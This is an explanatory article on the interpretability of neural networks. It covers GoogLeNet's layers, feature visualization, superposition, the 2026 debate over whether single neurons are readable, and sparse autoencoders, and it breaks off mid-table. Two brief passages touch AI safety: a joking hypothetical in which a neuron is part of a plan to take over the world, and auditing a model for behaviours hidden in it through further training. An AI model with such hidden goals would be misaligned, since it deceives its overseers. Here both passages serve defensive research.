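# Explaining the middle layers of neural networks: from small convolutional networks to very large models

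## What it means to explain the middle of a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "labrador retriever", through a series of steps called layers. What each layer computes depends on numbers called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples until the outputs are right. People design the layers and the training procedure, but they almost never know what the layers between input and output end up computing (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what those layers compute.

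Much of the field's early work used one image classifier, GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), which has 6.8 million parameters. The largest publicly downloadable models now have more than two trillion. Whether methods developed on GoogLeNet carry over to these models depends partly on engineering and cost, and partly on what an explanation is supposed to identify: a single neuron, a combination of neurons, a chain of neurons across layers, or something a person would recognise, such as an ear.

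### One photograph, layer by layer

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced GoogLeNet, lists the size of every layer, so it is easy to follow a photograph of a labrador through the network. The photograph enters as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 64 filters across it, each a grid of weights covering 7 × 7 pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the values underneath by its weights and adds the products. If the sum is negative, the output is zero. The filters move two pixels at a time, so the result is a 112 × 112 grid with 64 numbers at each position.

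Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it. The grid shrinks and the list of numbers at each position grows. Roughly halfway through, the photograph has become a block of 14 × 14 × 512 numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article built around GoogLeNet, pictures such a block as a cube. Two of its dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, meaning the filter that produced the number. Each number in the cube is an activation. In a convolutional network, researchers usually use "neuron" to mean a whole channel, one filter with its outputs at all positions, though some articles use the word only for one channel at one position.

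At the end, the network averages a 7 × 7 × 1,024 block over its positions and uses the 1,024 averages to compute a score for each of 1,000 classes. A final step turns the scores into probabilities.

Channels respond to different things at different depths. In GoogLeNet, according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), early layers respond to textures and simple patterns, middle layers respond to things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and the last layers correspond to the classes themselves. In a middle layer, sand and water activate separate combinations of neurons, and both raise the score for "sandbar". Near the output, the two combinations have merged into one. For the labrador, the middle layers contain several channels for floppy ears, which respond to ears of different droopiness or length.

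Nearly all of today's largest models are transformers, and these have a different anatomy. A transformer for images cuts the picture into patches, commonly 16 × 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches out of a 224 × 224 photograph. A transformer for text cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each patch or token becomes a list of numbers, and the layers then alternate between two operations. Attention computes, for each position, how much weight to give to the other positions, and brings over information from them in proportion. A feed-forward step then works on each position separately, and this step contains neurons in much the same sense as before. Neither operation overwrites the list of numbers at a position. Each adds its result to it, so that at any depth the list is a running sum:

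state = starting list + all attention results so far + all feed-forward results so far

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it complicates the idea of a middle layer. In GoogLeNet, the 512 channels of a layer are both what the layer computes and what the next layer receives. In a transformer, the neurons sit in a side branch, and their output is added to the stream. The individual numbers in the stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and get very nearly the same outputs. Position is also a weaker guide to what an activation depends on. In a convolutional network, an activation depends on a region of the image around its position, and that region grows layer by layer, whereas the first attention step in a transformer can bring in information from the far corner of the image. Sharkey and colleagues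 also cite evidence that language models spread some representations over several attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) or several layers.

### The whole path and its two halves

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heat map over the photograph, with the regions that mattered most for the label in red. It covers the whole path from input to output. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, trace the idea to a simple procedure: cover one part of the image at a time and record how the output changes. Faster methods use gradients, that is, the rate at which the class score changes when some number in the network changes a little. Grad-CAM, one of the best known, works in four steps:

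1. Take the channels of a late convolutional layer, and compute the gradient of the "labrador" score with respect to each activation.
2. Average the gradients over all positions, which gives one weight per channel.
3. Multiply each channel's grid of activations by its weight, add the grids together, and set negative values to zero.
4. Stretch the resulting small grid over the photograph.

In the last block of GoogLeNet, that small grid has 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Such a heat map can show that the score depended on the region around the dog's head, but not whether the network responded there to the ear, the fur or the collar. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also criticises the use of pixels in explanations, because the meaning of one pixel depends on its neighbours, changes with brightness and contrast, and is remote from an idea like "labrador".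 Grad-CAM does use the channels of a hidden layer, but it adds them together into one map that doesn't show them separately.

One can instead split the path from input to output at a middle layer, then explain what in the input makes a given unit there active and how that unit's activity affects the output. Sharkey and colleagues divide descriptions of a network's components in the same way and would prefer to have both kinds for any component.

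The second half needs its own tools. One that takes little compute is attribution, which in its simplest form multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation. If a floppy-ear channel has activation 3, and the labrador score rises by 0.2 for each unit of increase, the channel gets credit for 0.6. This treats the rest of the network as linear, which can be a poor approximation. Interventions are more direct. The experimenter changes an activation, runs the rest of the network, and observes the output. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a language model processes "the capital of France is", and the experimenter replaces some activations with those from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris to Rome, those activations carried what differed between the two prompts. The test doesn't show which activations carry what the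 prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

The two halves of an explanation, what activates a unit and what the unit affects, can give quite different impressions of the same unit. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a group of activations in a middle layer of GoogLeNet that corresponds to windows. The group contributes strongly to the class "fireboat", which is reasonable because a fireboat has a cabin with windows, but it contributes even more to "streetcar", which nobody could have inferred from pictures of windows alone.

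The vocabulary is unsettled. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) uses "middle-to-end learning" to mean finding readable patterns in the middle layers of a trained network and building a new model on top of them with a little human help. In one system the paper reviews, the computer picked out objects that its current model of an object's parts could not account for and asked a person about them. It located parts at least as well as a standard detector, using between a sixth and a third as many part annotations. Zhang and Zhu expected middle-to-end learning to remain a fundamental research direction. "End-to-middle" has no fixed definition, but the natural reading is that the "end" is the input, so an end-to-middle explanation describes how the input produces the state of a middle layer.

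### A place and a level of description

"Middle" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can be a place in the network, any layer between input and output. It can also be a level of description that is larger than a pixel, smaller than the whole decision, and about the right size for a person to reason with. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) is concerned with the level of description when it defines interpretability as the ability to give explanations in terms a human can understand. For images, where the raw input is pixels, these terms are patches of the image or visual concepts such as colours, textures, parts and objects. For DNA or protein sequences, they are motifs, short patterns that biologists already know.

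A floppy-ear channel is in the middle in both senses, because it sits in a middle layer and represents a middle-level feature. Other things are in the middle in only one sense. An ear-shaped segment of the photograph is a middle-level feature, but one can pick it out without looking inside the network. Most of what sits in a middle layer, meanwhile, is not at a level people can easily understand. The halfway block in GoogLeNet, for example, holds 100,352 activations for a single photograph.

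Gilpin and colleagues describe a tension between interpretability and completeness. Printing every parameter and operation of a network would explain it completely, but for ResNet, an image classifier that came after GoogLeNet, that means about 50 million parameters and ten billion operations per image, and nobody would understand the printout. A short description that people like may predict very little of what the network does. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* compromises by grouping activations that rise and fall together. It arranges the halfway block as a table of 196 positions by 512 channels and approximates the table with a handful of groups, each with its own set of positions and its own mix of channels. The groups are few enough to read, but each photograph needs new ones, and any grouping loses information. Useful units have to be few and meaningful, and should preferably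 stay the same from one input to the next, but it is hard to meet all these requirements at once.

### Two basic tools

The simplest way to find out what a neuron in a middle layer responds to is to run a large collection of images through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look at the top few, called its top-activating examples. These are real images, and the ones further down the list show what activates the neuron weakly. But things often occur together in photographs, so the top images may not show which of them the neuron responds to. If every top image shows a dog on grass, the neuron may respond to dogs, to grass, or to an outdoor shade of green.

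The other method, described in *Feature Visualization* (2017) by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, generates an image that strongly activates the neuron. It starts from random noise, computes how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. Because pixels change only to raise the activation, the method helps to separate what activates the neuron from what merely tends to appear beside it in photographs.

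Optimising an image to activate a neuron, without any constraints, produces fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. Practitioners therefore penalise fine detail, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before every step so that only robust patterns survive. Some use a second model to keep the image natural, but then they don't know which parts of the image come from which model. A single synthetic image can also mislead. For one GoogLeNet neuron, the method produced something like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the method was used to generate several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture described the neuron better. One of the real photographs that activated the neuron showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

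Neither tool proves that a description is right. Both depend on a person (or, increasingly, another model) to say what the images have in common, and people readily find common features. Sharkey and colleagues report that even arbitrary directions in a layer's activation space can often be given plausible interpretations. In one study of a language model, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

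Feature visualization is also limited on larger networks because its many settings were worked out mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found this when applying it to nine different models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, and had to devise a new procedure for choosing the settings. They found no generally accepted method for vision transformers, so they left out the synthetic images for those models.

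### Several features in one neuron

Both tools regularly reveal neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things, such as a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

A popular explanation is superposition. It assumes that a property of the input, such as "there is a floppy ear", corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, which has one axis per neuron. Such a direction is called a feature. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than that by using directions that are not all at right angles, and this causes little interference because most features are absent from most inputs.

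The smallest example has two neurons and three features, A, B and C. Put the three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Adding up the directions of a set of features stores them as one pair of numbers. Multiplying that pair by a feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products reads the feature back. A direction read against itself gives 1, and read against either of the others it gives −0.5, which is the interference. Setting negative readings to zero, as GoogLeNet's filters do, removes the interference when only one feature is present.

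| Features present | The two neurons | Readings for A, B, C | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the reading is perfect. With two, both come back at half strength. With all three, they cancel, leaving the layer in the same state as if none were present. These errors matter less when the features are rarer. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 0.03% of inputs, so the layer can represent a third feature with almost no loss of accuracy. If each is present half the time, two or more coincide in half of all inputs, which makes the scheme useless.

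The example also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. The first neuron goes up for A and down for both B and C, and the second goes up for B and down for C. Each feature has a definite direction, but neither neuron stands for a single feature, so the neurons would be confusing to anyone who inspected them one by one. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the dimension.

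Superposition remains a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues think it is unclear whether it is fundamentally true or just useful to work with, and the field has no agreed formal definition of a feature. Still, the hypothesis has guided much of the research, especially the search for tools that can recover the overlapping directions. The best known of these tools is the sparse autoencoder.

### What scale covers

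Calling a model "larger" than GoogLeNet can mean at least four things: it has more parameters, more training data, a different architecture or a different training objective. Zimmermann and colleagues chose nine vision models to cover such differences. The models range from GoogLeNet's 6.8 million parameters to 89 million, and from about one million training images to 400 million. They include convolutional networks and transformers, and one model trained to resist deliberately misleading images. The effects of the four differences are still hard to separate. The models trained on 400 million images used CLIP's objective of matching images with captions, while their counterparts were trained to assign class labels. If one group were easier to interpret than the other, either the data or the objective could be the reason.

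Current models differ from GoogLeNet in all four ways. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a language model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called it the largest model with downloadable weights when it came out in July 2026. Alibaba announced a model with 2.4 trillion parameters the same week, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported another release in October. Both Kimi models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. The model card for *Kimi K3* gives enough detail for a comparison.

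| | GoogLeNet | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.8 million | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters active at a time | 6.8 million | 104 billion |
| Layers | 22 | 93 |
| Numbers per position, midway | 512 | 7,168 |
| Neurons in one middle layer | 512 | about 2.75 million |

The last figure for Kimi K3 is the product of 896 experts and 3,072 neurons in each. The parameters have grown about 400,000-fold and the neurons in a layer about 5,000-fold, but the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer is only 14 times as long. The work of labelling every neuron has therefore grown by a very different amount from the work of studying directions in the residual stream, although if the superposition hypothesis is right, there could be far more directions worth labelling than the stream's 7,168 dimensions.

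So the choice of unit matters more as models grow, and researchers have defended seven positions on it:

- The single neuron is the right unit, since it is a part the network actually has.
- The right unit is the sparse feature, a direction that a sparse autoencoder recovers from a layer's activations.
- Some properties, such as the angle of a curve, vary continuously, and the right unit for them is a curved surface in activation space.
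- No unit within one layer is enough, and an explanation should describe circuits, which are units in several layers together with the connections between them.
- People should fix the terms first, as parts and concepts they recognise, and then look for these in the network or the input.
- It is better to train networks whose middle layers are readable from the start than to decipher ordinary ones afterwards.
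- The unit is secondary, and an explanation is as good as what people can do with it, such as predicting a failure or correcting one.

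## The view that single neurons are the right unit

Neurons are the natural first candidate for the unit of study because they are already part of the network. A neuron's weights can be read directly from the model file, whereas finding a sparse feature requires fitting a second model to the activations and then showing that it represents the first accurately. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues proposed studying a network's parts one at a time, much as early biologists studied cells. Their formal claim was about features, but nearly every feature they showed was a single neuron of InceptionV1.

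### From curves to cats and cars

Their best evidence came from curve detectors, a family of neurons in an early layer. Each responds to a curved edge at one orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations. Because it is hard to be sure that a neuron detects curves, the team checked in several ways. Feature visualization produced curves, and the photographs that activated the neurons most had curves in the right place and at the right angle. When the researchers drew artificial curves and rotated them, one neuron's activation fell as that of the neuron tuned to the next orientation rose. The incoming weights also appeared to build a curve from short lines.

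Deeper in the network, Olah and his colleagues found neuron 4e:55 (layer 4e, channel 55), which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They ruled out a common feature because the images synthesized to activate it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork. Another example seemed to show the cause. A neuron that detected cars passed its signal to neurons in the next layer that mostly responded to dogs, as if the network were storing information about cars wherever it had room. They called this superposition.

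If networks store cars in dog neurons because they have too few neurons, labelling neurons one by one is nearly hopeless, and much of the field concluded that it was. By 2023, when Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explained the subject to a general audience, the cat-and-car neuron was a standard example of why single neurons are the wrong unit.

Results from CLIP, which was trained on several hundred times as many images as InceptionV1, were more encouraging. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Gabriel Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, describes a CLIP neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". These inputs are at least as mixed as cats and cars, but the connection between them is obvious. The breadth of such neurons also had practical consequences, as when CLIP classified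 an apple as an iPod after the researchers stuck a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on it.

These were hand-picked cases, though, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all neurons is clear. No team can inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by eye.

### Labelling neurons automatically

Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI handed the job to language models in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They studied GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. Their procedure for each neuron was as follows:

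1. Collect short passages of text that activate the neuron strongly, and give them to GPT-4 with the activation at every token written as a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a short label, such as "references to ships".
2. Give the label to a second copy of GPT-4, together with other passages but without their activations. This copy predicts the activation at every token.
3. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means that the label was no help.

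The prediction step checks each label against the neuron's actual activations, so a label can't score well merely by sounding plausible. Only about 1.7% of the neurons, some 5,200, reached a correlation of 0.7, at which the label accounts for roughly half of the variation in activation. That count is generous, because half of the test passages were ones that activated the neuron strongly. On randomly chosen text alone, only about 0.2% of neurons reached 0.7. Labels written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4's skill at writing labels wasn't the only obstacle.

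### The case for a second look

Cammarata had worked on all three of these projects and came away pessimistic. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and most of the field had misread the evidence. He called the essay a working hypothesis.

He begins with 4e:55. He had seen its grid of images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might all show. The answer was a V shape. A cat's face tapers towards the chin, and a car seen from a front corner comes to a point. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. The pool table is the most persuasive example, because someone would have reason to expect it if they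 thought the neuron detected V shapes, but not if they thought it detected cats and cars.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao Yunyi 高允毅, 2026) gives Cammarata's explanation of why nobody noticed this for so long. Feature visualization looks for the highest possible activation, and InceptionV1 was trained on so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the synthetic images. Cammarata's team changed the settings to keep the optimisation close to the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked at what drives the neuron most strongly negative, which is how they found the round shapes.

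Gao explains the car hidden among dogs similarly, arguing that the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as do many dogs and some cars in photographs. The superposition reading required a later part of the network to recover the car from that combination of neurons, but Cammarata found that none does. He adds that this was the only such circuit his group ever published or saw.

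In place of superposition, Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization. Early in training, a neuron responds to one narrow feature, then it comes to respond to others, each related to what was there before. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. In another case, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog thezvi, a neuron responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found that they were "pr" words too.

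Both hypotheses allow for a neuron with a confusing list of inputs, but they predict different results when a network has too few neurons. Under superposition, the network packs unrelated things into the same neuron. Under recursive generalization, its neurons become coarser, so that one car neuron covers many kinds of car. According to Gao, Cammarata tested this by cutting a layer of InceptionV1 that contains the curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable. One covered curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for particular angles, and two covered round shapes.

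That result is striking, but it is a rather weak test of superposition. Overlapping directions are useful only when features are rare, and curves and circles appear in almost every photograph. Superposing them would help little even in a network short of space, so someone who believes in superposition could also have expected merged curve detectors here. A better test would be a layer that represents many rare, specific features, such as a later layer of a language model.

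Cammarata accepts that InceptionV1's late layers were messy. He blames the architecture, which made those layers learn badly, and the tools, which made them look worse than they were. Using later improvements to the architecture but the same model size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable.

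### What the percentages measure

The figures that drew the most attention are for language models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, allowing for a few minor offshoots. Some 7% do two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He also went back to GPT-2 XL and, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. These figures measure something different from the 1.7% of 2023, so comparing them doesn't show that interpretability has improved fortyfold or more.

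One difference is the pole, which is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In GPT-2 XL the negative side hardly matters, because the activation function lets almost nothing through below zero. Qwen's neurons multiply two numbers, each a weighted sum of what comes in:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU stays close to zero when its input is strongly negative and close to the input itself when the input is strongly positive. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron is active, and "up" largely determines the sign. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A negative activation subtracts those weights, which can affect the output quite differently, so it makes sense to label the two sides, or poles, separately. However, doing so raises the score. If 90% of poles had one job, and the two poles of a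 neuron were independent, both poles would have one job in only 81% of neurons, and even those neurons could have two jobs in total, one for each pole.

Cammarata says the share of neurons that do one job depends on how weak an activation one counts, the depth of the layer and what qualifies as "one thing". His neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and his Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He treats these as related offshoots, but a stricter judge might count them as separate jobs. The auditing tool could also make a neuron look less unified than it was. It looked only at the text that came before, so it listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". In samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons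 that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer to 97%. He warns against relying too much on any single number and says he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

An invented example shows how far apart a judgement of this kind and the 2023 score can be. Suppose that a neuron responds to the word just after "Titanic", and its label is "mentions of the Titanic". For the sentence "The Titanic sank in 1912", the activations would look like this:

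| | The | Titanic | sank | in | 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the rows is −0.25, so the label fails the 2023 test badly on this sentence. But every passage that activates the neuron is about the Titanic, and a reader who went through them would readily say that the neuron has one main job. The reader is judging what the neuron is about, while the score depends on exactly when and how strongly it responds.

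| | 2023 project | GPT-2 XL, second look | Qwen3-32B audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was counted | all 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | neuron poles |
| What it took to pass | a label that predicts activations with a correlation of at least 0.7 | one main meaning | one main job, with related offshoots allowed |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

With 500 neurons, chance would move a figure of 70% by only about four percentage points in either direction, so the small sample matters little. But the columns aren't directly comparable, because the criterion and the tools changed between the first and the second, and the model and the thing counted changed as well between the second and the third. Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is solid and in some ways overstated, also objects that the step from 1.7% to 90% wasn't a like-for-like comparison. A like-for-like comparison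 would require using the 2023 scoring method on labels that current models write for GPT-2 XL's own neurons.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that kind of test. AI agents experimented on neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, and wrote a description of each neuron. The researchers then tested what another model could do with the description alone.

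Given a description of the neuron, a model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This task is easier than it sounds, because random text seldom has anything to do with the neuron's subject, so even a vague description is enough. Better evidence comes from a test in which a model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. For strong activations, these predictions could undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

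Tigges and colleagues give a reason for the restriction to strong activations. Neurons have most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. So the readable part of a neuron's behaviour is also, on average, the part that affects the model's predictions most.

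Other models seem to need a larger share of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% as a fixed budget for 23 open models and measured what share of its neurons each had to keep active. About 7.8% had been enough for Goodfire's model, but the models of the Gemma 3 family, which have no separate experts, needed between 21.5% and 37.9%. The larger Gemma models needed a smaller share, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, which leaves far more to read for anyone who wants to read them all.

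Tigges and colleagues also replace "one main job" with a less subjective criterion. For each neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group cases with similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the others. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Cammarata wrote that results were similar in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and that the companion would include more about them. But the companion's three main results come from a 35-billion-parameter model, one-eightieth the size of Kimi K3. The claim that the method works at trillions of parameters is therefore much less well supported than the claim that it works at 35 billion.

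### Is "one main job" too loose?

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

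A determined reader can find a common thread in almost any list, even one that belongs to an arbitrary direction in activation space. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates the problem with an example meant to support Cammarata, an imagined neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. If a chain of associations also counts as one meaning, as in the step from "iy" to "do it yourself", it becomes hard to say what a polysemantic neuron would look like.

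The number of meanings counted in a neuron depends heavily on how finely the person or program doing the counting divides them. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents break a neuron's behaviour into single conditions and cluster them by similarity, so that one neuron might get a cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions. In an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the system produced about five clusters per neuron. That needn't contradict Cammarata, who might count the five as one job with offshoots.

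Cammarata has partly retreated from his claim about 4e:55. Gao quotes him as saying that the neuron doesn't recognise cats or cars at all. In a revision on 30 October, according to Head Topics, he clarified that it does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This weaker claim explains why one neuron detects both, but "V shape" is no longer a complete account of when the neuron responds, and anyone who treated it as one would expect too strong a response to a plain V.

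His broader reply is that the exact number of meanings doesn't matter much. If two or three meanings share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, he would call it one neuron with a few grouped meanings. He no longer thinks of neurons as nouns. In the passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he prefers to ask "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". This has some merit, since the network's categories need not match those of English. But the claim that the network treats the meanings as similar needs evidence, and a list of activating inputs can't provide it.

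A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs can still have a consistent effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who did the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also to the writer of the Bible's fourth Gospel. These inputs seem as unrelated as cats and cars, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

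In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is the best support for the single-neuron view from outside Goodfire, though it supports a narrower claim than Cammarata's. A neuron can add one concept at a time and still be active in unrelated situations, as the John neuron is. The result is therefore useful for predicting what a neuron will do next, but it doesn't help much with inferring from the neuron's activity what the input text is about.

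### A partial reading and a complete one

Nanda's other objection would hold even if every label were right. He argues in Hindustan Times that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. In a joking example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and labels for single neurons reveal little about what any pair does. The weak activations leave another gap, because a small rise in average loss can hide a large effect on some rare behaviour, and safety researchers are often looking for rare behaviours.

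Another critic is Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he put the share of a leading model's workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because one can know the main job of most parts of a machine and still understand very little of how it works.

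In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata answers that understanding some parts of a network makes other parts easier to understand, just as each solved entry in a crossword narrows down its neighbours. He thinks that mapping the whole network may be easier than searching for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller mechanisms. He expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, but he calls the most ambitious version of the argument highly speculative. Nanda's point about guarantees still holds, because a crossword's grid shows when it is finished and nobody has an equivalent for a neural network.

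Partial readings can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their labels and outputs, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model through further training. But an auditor who finds nothing would want to know how much of the model remains unread. If the rates for Qwen3-32B held in Kimi K3, a single middle layer, with its 2.75 million neurons and twice as many poles, would contain between 110,000 and 220,000 poles that nobody yet understands.

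## The view that sparse features are the right unit

Labelling neurons one by one makes sense only if neurons are the right units for interpreting a layer. If the superposition hypothesis is true, they aren't, and more careful labelling won't help. Researchers would first have to recover the overlapping directions in which the layer stores its features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call dictionary learning the natural approach for anyone who accepts the hypothesis. This method looks for a list of directions such that a few of them are enough to rebuild any one set of activations. In a transformer's residual stream, the case for directions doesn't depend on superposition, because the individual numbers there have no special meaning.

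Nobody knows in advance what the directions are or how many there are. Researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of one layer of a larger network.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run a large collection of texts or images through the model and record the activations of the chosen layer. Each recorded list of activations, x, is one training example. The SAE's encoder computes a strength f for every feature, and its decoder uses those strengths to rebuild x:

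fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Here eᵢ holds the encoder weights for feature i, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. ReLU sets negative results to zero. The direction of feature i is dᵢ, which has length 1. Both bᵢ and c are constants. Researchers call the list of directions the dictionary and choose its size, m, which is usually many times the number of dimensions in x.

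Training adjusts the weights, the directions and the constants to make this loss small:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the total feature strength. Without this penalty, a large dictionary could rebuild x from small amounts of hundreds of directions, and no feature would mean anything in particular.

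Suppose that a layer has three neurons and the dictionary has four directions:

floppy ear = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), grass = (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3), collar = (1/3, −2/3, 2/3), wheel = (1, 0, 0)

A photograph contains a floppy ear at strength 6 and grass at strength 3, so the layer's activations are 6 × floppy ear + 3 × grass = (2, 5, 4). All three neurons are active, and you can't tell from their values alone that the picture contains two things. Reading (2, 5, 4) against each direction gives 6 for the ear, 3 for the grass, 0 for the collar and 2 for the wheel. The photograph has no wheel, so the reading of 2 is interference. The encoder must remove it, either by subtracting something from every reading or by keeping only the largest ones.

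| | Floppy ear | Grass | Collar | Wheel | Rebuilt activations |
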